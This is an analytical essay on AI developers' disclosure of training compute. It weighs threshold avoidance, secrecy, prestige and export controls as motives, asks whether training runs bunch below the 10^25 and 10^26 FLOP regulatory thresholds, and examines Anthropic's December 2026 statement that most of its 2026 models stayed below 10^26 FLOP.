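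OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed more than half of the models on the list, but none of their models has a high-precision estimate. This is what one would expect if the companies were guarding commercial secrets, since they earn large sums from closed models. But both of xAI's models are in the high-precision group, although xAI tied for the lowest score on the 2025 Index. Its public boasts about Grok gave outsiders more useful information than its formal documentation did.

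The comparison partly reflects how the companies release their models. The developer of an open-weight model gives away less by publishing its compute. Open-weight models also tend to be smaller. In Epoch AI's early count of 81 large models, almost half had downloadable weights, but most of those took only 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP to train. A developer might publish more because its model is open or small, or because the developer has fewer commercial secrets to protect.

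### Chinese and American companies

Alibaba and DeepSeek answered 28 per cent of the Index's compute questions, the same share as the nine American companies. Without IBM and Writer, the American share drops to 8 per cent. If export controls had made Chinese companies hide their compute, Alibaba and DeepSeek should have disclosed less than the American companies did.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI that also uses Epoch AI's data, finds a larger disclosure gap among American developers. It estimates that American models used more compute than Chinese ones, but warns that the recent comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers have not reported their totals.

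Alibaba and DeepSeek both released the weights of their flagship models, so the Index can't separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. DeepSeek also described H800 chips, which it could plausibly have bought legally. Export controls may have had more effect on later Chinese models that carry traces of Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs found no developer statement naming the hardware for those models. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending, but in the compulsory stock-market filings that Denain and Wu analysed.

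Some Chinese figures, including the one for DeepSeek's V3, are low, as we would expect if developers understated their compute because of export controls. But the controls are also meant to reduce the compute that Chinese companies can use, so an honest developer would report a low figure too.

### When did the silence begin?

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI withheld the model's training compute figure when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The United States introduced its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP seven months later, and the EU enacted its AI Act in 2024. European lawmakers were already negotiating the Act when GPT-4 was released, so OpenAI could have foreseen some regulation, but no law had yet set a compute threshold for it to avoid.

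The first Transparency Index, published in October 2023, found that all ten companies it scored, not just OpenAI, were opaque about their use of compute. President Biden signed his executive order the same month, so their opacity predates the order.

| Legal change | Evidence from before | Evidence from after |
|---|---|---|
| US order with a 10^26 threshold, October 2023 | OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's compute, and all ten companies in the first Index were opaque about computational costs | Several companies revealed their FLOP for the first time in the 2024 Index, and Meta published Llama 3.1's |
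| Trump revokes the order, January 2025 | No known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP | xAI gave multiples for Grok 3 but no total |
| EU duties at 10^25, August 2025 | Two of 13 companies had given final-run compute | No leading model has a reported figure |
| California's duties at 10^26, January 2026 | EU duties had applied for five months | Almost no leading model has even an outside estimate |

Disclosure improved in the year after the first threshold appeared, although the threshold motive should have made it worse. This is weak evidence against the motive, because the Index had started asking companies for reports and few companies were near 10^26 FLOP.

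Companies that had kept their training compute private because of Biden's order could have started publishing it once the order was revoked. No rush of disclosures followed, but this is weak evidence about the order's effect, because the EU's duties were only months away and the order's threshold had been too high to affect most models.

The 2025 Index mostly reflects what companies disclosed before the EU's duties applied. Companies chose flagship models as of May 2025, and the researchers finished preparing the reports in June. Wan and colleagues think the EU rules had little effect on the scores. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report that spring, after the EU had enacted the law but before the duties applied.

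The period since then seems to fit the threshold motive better, because almost every recent leading model lacks an estimate. But one of Epoch AI's main estimation methods had also stopped working. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. As more leading models became reasoning models, estimates would have disappeared even if developers had kept disclosing as much as before.

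Companies have withheld other details over the same period. The *AI Index Report* finds that notable models were about as likely to have open training code as unreleased code in 2020, but that by 2023 most came without it. In 2025 developers kept the code private for 80 of 95 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. A company worried about a threshold has a reason to hide these numbers, because others could use them to calculate its compute. But training code alone doesn't reveal how much compute a company used, so the broader decline in disclosure is more consistent with commercial secrecy.

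Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice, under which the AI Office can obtain a model's compute on request. None of the five gave the Index a compute figure for its final run, but withholding the figure from the public doesn't hide it from the AI Office. Withholding it could still help them in California, where developers don't have to report it.

### Is there bunching near the thresholds?

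Epoch AI's mid-2025 list can show whether there is a gap just above 10^25 FLOP. The 25 models with numerical estimates fall into these ranges, which narrow towards the threshold because each covers the same proportional increase up to 10^26:

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.8×10^25 FLOP | 8 |
| 1.8 to 3.2×10^25 | 6 |
| 3.2 to 5.6×10^25 | 8 |
| 5.6×10^25 to 10^26 | 1 |
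| Above 10^26 | 2 |

Six models on the list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. They include Huawei's Pangu Ultra, Zhipu's GLM-4 and Inflection-2, whose developer reported its total as 10^25 FLOP. Every model on the list was public before August 2025, when the EU's duties began to apply. The list therefore shows that developers weren't avoiding the range just above the threshold before then, but it is little evidence of what they did afterward.

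An excess of models just below the threshold is harder to check for, because Epoch AI compiled the list to find models above the threshold and included only a few smaller ones. Meta reported that Movie Gen, a video model, had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, which is the kind of figure a threshold might encourage developers to report. But Meta also published a total almost four times the threshold for Llama 3.1 405B, so it had no general policy of keeping its reported compute low.

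Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it thinks were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they used more. The list doesn't show whether most of them stopped at 9×10^24, which would be strong evidence of bunching, or were spread evenly from 2×10^24 to 2×10^25, which would be no evidence of it.

There is even less data around the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The nearest model below it is GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4×10^25 FLOP, and only Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 have numerical estimates above it. Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 probably used between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP, so it could be on either side of the threshold.

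xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP, a month after Trump revoked the executive order. The timing might suggest that developers had been waiting for the threshold to disappear. But the run would have taken about 135 days, so most of the training must have taken place while the order was in force.

### Why bunching could be there and not show

Few developers report their total training compute. Epoch AI lists only Inflection-2's total as directly reported, although Meta also published one for Llama 3.1. False reports would cause bunching in the reported figures, not in the true amounts of compute, so an outside estimate based on test scores might be accurate and still miss them.

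Developers that honestly stopped short of a threshold would cause bunching in the true amounts too, but Epoch AI's estimates aren't precise enough to reveal it. Epoch AI expects 90% of its estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value if labelled "Confident", a factor of 10 if "Likely" and a factor of 31 if "Speculative". The uncertainty often comes from developers' vague descriptions, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

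Suppose 100 developers all stopped at 9.5×10^24 FLOP, and an analyst looked for a cluster between 8×10^24 and 10^25. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results would be roughly:

| Nine in ten estimates are within a factor of | Models in the right range | Models wrongly placed above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, about the error the European Commission allows | 49 | 37 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
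| 10 | 6 | 49 |
| 31 | 4 | 49 |

Even with the best grade of outside estimate, the analyst would place only 13 of the 100 models correctly. Nearly half would appear to be above the threshold, although every developer had stayed below it.

Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from scores on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5×10^25. A smaller Llama 3 model had used 6.3×10^24, and the method gave 2.0×10^25. The method put both models above the EU's threshold when their actual compute was below it.

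Unclear definitions of training add further error. Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about whether a model's total includes fine-tuning, which the EU and California both count. If fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add a fifth to a base model's compute, a model that Epoch AI lists at 9×10^24 FLOP could count as 1.08×10^25 FLOP under the law.

Public data on training compute omit many models. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023 but had compute values for only 44. Models that companies never announce don't enter its database, and small models are less likely to qualify as notable. Developers with something to hide are more likely to withhold the details that an estimate needs, so the gaps aren't random. If developers disclosed nothing about their training, an outsider couldn't distinguish a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP from one trained with 9×10^24.

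Analysts could instead compare the number of models above a threshold with the number they would expect. In May 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated past trends to about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives central forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If the public count fell far short, developers might be stopping runs early or hiding large ones. But Epoch AI's plausible range for the start of 2027 is 10 to 80 models, so ten hidden models wouldn't be noticeable even if all the others were public.

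A shortfall could also have innocent causes. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips he thought OpenAI had. Using that many for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said, because the company also needed chips to serve its customers.

Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much compute to answer. The paper presents this as a weakness of training-compute thresholds, but it also means a developer could stay below a threshold for purely technical reasons.

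The lack of visible bunching is therefore not evidence that developers choose freely when to stop training or count their compute honestly. Detecting bunching would require many reported totals from after the laws took effect, all counted by the same rules and with enough records to check them. The table compares each prediction with the available evidence and, where they agree, lists other possible explanations.

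| Motive | Prediction | Finding | Other explanations for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Figures bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Untested since the laws took effect; no gap above 10^25 before August 2025 | Movie Gen's total just below 10^25 could be chance |
| Thresholds | Companies fall silent when laws apply | Partial match: estimates are scarce for the past year's models, but OpenAI's silence began before any threshold | Estimation from test scores fails for reasoning models; competition has grown |
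| Prestige | The largest runs come with published figures | Mostly no match: Meta published Llama 3.1's total, but current leading models have none | Meta may have published because the model was open-weight |
| Secrecy | Silence grows with commercial stakes | Match: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no high-precision estimates on the 2025 list | The same companies face regulation, lawsuits and energy critics |
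| Secrecy | Other technical details disappear too | Match: companies also withhold code, parameter counts and dataset sizes | Copyright disputes and the effort of documentation |
| Export controls | Chinese companies are quieter than American ones | No match in the 2025 Index; some later models have no named chips | Chinese companies may leave chips unnamed for commercial reasons |
| Export controls | Chinese companies report low figures | Match for DeepSeek-V3 | A real shortage of chips, efficient design and distillation |

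## Why did Anthropic say most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP?

Anthropic answered none of the 2025 Transparency Index's nine questions about compute. But on 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". No law required him to disclose this. He posted it during two public debates, over where the law should set its compute threshold and over how to slow AI development.

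### The two arguments

According to 机器之心, Anthropic had been asking since June 2026 for a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks opposed the company's approach to regulation. In September he argued that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). By 17 October he was attacking the threshold itself, saying in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

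The other argument was about pacing. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed pacing through "common limits", based partly on loss, that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better.

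OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own codebase (lower loss is better). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

On 30 November, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei appealed for federal legislation, Sacks again objected to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. He said it was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models and would burden smaller firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

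Anthropic published its own loss curve four days later. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI. The curve falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan also makes the claim about 10^26 FLOP in his post, so it is the company's position and not just one executive's remark.

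### What the statement leaves open

McCandlish named no models, gave no totals and did not explain how Anthropic counts. If a company releases 12 models in a year, "most" can mean seven small ones. Anthropic's range runs from the small Haiku models through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, and the largest could all be exceptions. His phrase about the frontier means that at least one model below the limit was not minor. But a model that pushed the frontier in February may have been far behind by December. Sacks could therefore be right that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP even if McCandlish's statement is accurate.

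backslashN restated the claim as being about Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part". Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the compute behind leading models, pointed out in a reply that McCandlish had said "most of the Claude models", which is a weaker claim.

The figure probably includes reinforcement learning, but the evidence is second-hand. backslashN reports that a later post on X clarified this. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article makes it slightly less clear, because it lists reinforcement learning with experiments and synthetic data as work that still needs enormous compute, and contrasts all three with the total for a single training run. Whether reinforcement learning is included could matter legally, because a model with 7×10^25 FLOP of pre-training and as much again of reinforcement learning would total 1.4×10^26, which is over California's threshold.

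Other choices about what to count could matter as much. Developers can train an existing model further and release it under a new name. If Anthropic counted only the added compute, several releases could each fall below 10^26 FLOP even though the cumulative total was above it. A small Claude model trained on a larger one's answers would also seem to have used little compute if Anthropic left out the larger model's compute.

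### The precedent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had corrected an overestimate in much the same way before. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 in his newsletter *One Useful Thing* as part of a new generation of models. Anthropic contacted him after publication, and he added a note saying that, according to the company, Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger.

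No policy dispute at the time explains that correction. President Trump had revoked the federal 10^26 reporting order a month earlier, California had not yet passed SB 53, and Anthropic's campaign for a 10^25 threshold was more than a year away. The company may simply have wanted to fix a mistake. It also had a commercial reason to quote a low cost, because investors had just seen DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure and were wondering why American models were so expensive. The promise of bigger models would have reassured anyone who took a small figure as a sign of weakness.

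### Did the disclosure cost Anthropic anything?

The most generous explanation is that Anthropic gave up an advantage to inform the public. Pachocki had admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and Anthropic's curve must do the same. The compute statement also helps competitors, because a rival that thought it needed 10^27 FLOP to compete, at a cost of more than $1 billion, now has reason to look for better methods.

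Anthropic had guarded this kind of information earlier in the year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it credited the model's gains to human research but called the details "research-sensitive". Outsiders suspected that Anthropic had also scaled up its training compute.

But by December, Anthropic was also under public pressure to disclose more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic to publish its loss and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did". A company that presents itself as the careful one would not welcome that comparison. This pressure could explain the loss curve. It explains the compute statement less well, since OpenAI had not published FLOP figures that Anthropic needed to match.

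### Was it an efficiency claim?

McCandlish's statement makes Anthropic's engineers look good, because a strong model trained with little compute implies good methods. Kaplan draws that conclusion himself, arguing, according to 机器之心, that most of the growth in models' abilities now comes from algorithmic progress. Anthropic has also filed a prospectus, which gives it a reason to impress investors.

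Some of Anthropic's other evidence measures how fast training code runs, so it supports the claim less than it seems to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Faster code can let the same chips finish the same operations sooner, which raises utilisation and lowers the cost without changing the FLOP count. To need fewer FLOP, a developer has to find methods that let a model learn more from each operation.

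If Anthropic meant to boast about efficiency, naming one leading model and giving its total training compute would have been far more impressive. Kaplan also wrote that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which justifies spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Looking efficient was probably a welcome side effect, though it is also the motive that best fits the 2025 precedent.

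### The case for a lower line

Two explanations come from McCandlish himself, who said the low figures mattered for regulation and for pacing. The state laws impose duties starting at 10^26 FLOP. If models that advance the frontier use less, the laws miss some of the models they were written to cover, and a lower threshold would cover more of them. The statement also undercuts Sacks's argument that leading models are a hundred times above 10^25 FLOP. California's AB 1, introduced three days later, would adopt the lower threshold.

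However, an upper limit on the model's compute suggests that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high without showing that 10^25 is low enough. The lower threshold would cover the model if "considerably less" meant 3×10^25 FLOP, but not if it meant 8×10^24. It would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of that decline.

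Anthropic's campaign for a lower threshold seems to rule out a wish to escape regulation, since a company with that motive would not normally ask for more of its models to be covered. Sacks charges that large firms can afford such rules more easily than their rivals, so asking for them may be a way to hold smaller companies back. The arithmetic gives him some support. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be more than a third of the $14 million a start-up might spend on a 10^25 FLOP run, but about 0.05 per cent of what Anthropic spends on compute in a single quarter.

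The strength of the charge depends on who would be exempt. Anthropic's proposal concerned large developers, and AB 1's spending test would exempt most small ones from its strongest duties. Sacks's word "eventually" matters, though, because a fixed compute threshold covers smaller companies as chips get cheaper. Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay hurts Anthropic more than its rivals, at least in the short term, so a company interested only in burdening others would have little reason to do it.

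Even if Sacks is right about the motive, Anthropic would not be understating its compute to escape the rules, because the lower threshold it is campaigning for would apply to it too. But the campaign gives it another reason to understate, which affects how far to trust the number. Anyone who wants a lower threshold, whether for safety or for commercial advantage, benefits if frontier models appear to need little compute.

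The EU's AI Office can check Anthropic's statement by asking for each model's total training compute, though the public can't see the answer. If the statement were false, Anthropic would have to either give the office a false figure too or reveal the contradiction.

### Did it tell regulators which models the law covers?

A company could use such a statement to put on record that laws with a 10^26 FLOP threshold don't cover most of its models. Anthropic chose exactly that threshold, and its count reportedly includes reinforcement learning, as California's does. A public explanation might be useful if anyone later asked why a model had no transparency report.

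Anthropic didn't name the models, though, so a regulator can't tell which ones it considers exempt. The exemption would also be less useful if even one Claude model used more than 10^26 FLOP, because Anthropic would still need a safety framework. This explanation has the least support of all. Anthropic may have used the 10^26 figure only because people were already arguing about it.

### What it means for pacing

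A limit on the size of training runs would do little to slow a company that can keep improving its models while staying below the limit. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research.

backslashN saw a threat to international agreements as well. One proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models. A 60-day run of 3×10^25 FLOP needs about 17,000 H100s instead of the 57,000 for 10^26, and the smaller cluster would be easier to hide. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. By his guess, matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP even with the latest methods.

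McCandlish's point has less force against the main proposals of November 2026, because they don't limit the size of a single run. The restrictions on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean and Westover and Sheffield have in mind would apply even if every training run were small. OpenAI's proposal relied on loss, and Kaplan spent most of his article on that. His main evidence compares loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests:

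| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Reinforcement learning made o3 much more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses also can't be compared, because the companies use different text and divide it into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic therefore had both a competitive and a technical reason to resist OpenAI's measure.

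Kaplan also warns that a limit would tempt developers to make their loss look worse. They could do this without weakening the finished model by changing how training winds down or adding other objectives. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by distorting it. To look weaker on the capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

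### How outsiders revised their estimates

Nesov's reply shows how much guesswork a single upper limit can set off. He had guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's statement he cut that by a factor of four and looked for a model design that would fit:

| Nesov's guesses for Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
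| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Compute implied by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.0×10^26 FLOP | 7.3×10^25 FLOP |

None of these numbers comes from Anthropic. The revised set is consistent with Anthropic's statement, but so are many others. If Nesov had kept 120 tokens per parameter and cut the model to 370 billion parameters, the total would have been 9.9×10^25 FLOP, also under 10^26. He chose among the possibilities partly based on which fit his estimates of Anthropic's profit margins.

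He still thinks Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too, and puts Fable 5 at about 3×10^26. An earlier comment under *my picture of the present in ai* suggested that Mythos was large enough to use 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish's statement doesn't contradict either guess, because Mythos and Fable 5 could be among the exceptions.

Rivals would have learned much more from an exact figure. Suppose a competitor would need 5×10^26 FLOP to match a particular Claude model. If it knew that Anthropic used less than 10^26 for that model, it could conclude that Anthropic was more than 5 times as efficient. If it knew the exact total was 2×10^25, it would calculate a ratio of 25 and have a much stronger reason to change its methods. The competitor can't actually make even the lower estimate, because it doesn't know which models used less than 10^26. Anyone who had already guessed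 that the model used 5×10^25 learned almost nothing from the statement.

### Can other companies' silence be read in the same way?

Anthropic's statement doesn't show that OpenAI's or Google's models also used less than 10^26 FLOP, because a company is more likely to volunteer a limit when it helps its case, as it did for Anthropic. OpenAI's and Google's silence doesn't show that their models used more than 10^26 FLOP either, since they may be withholding compute figures for any of the reasons that kept Anthropic quiet until December.

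Anthropic is also unusual in campaigning for a lower threshold. A developer that opposed a 10^25 FLOP threshold would want lawmakers to believe that frontier models need far more compute than that, so it might advertise its largest training run or say nothing about its smaller ones.
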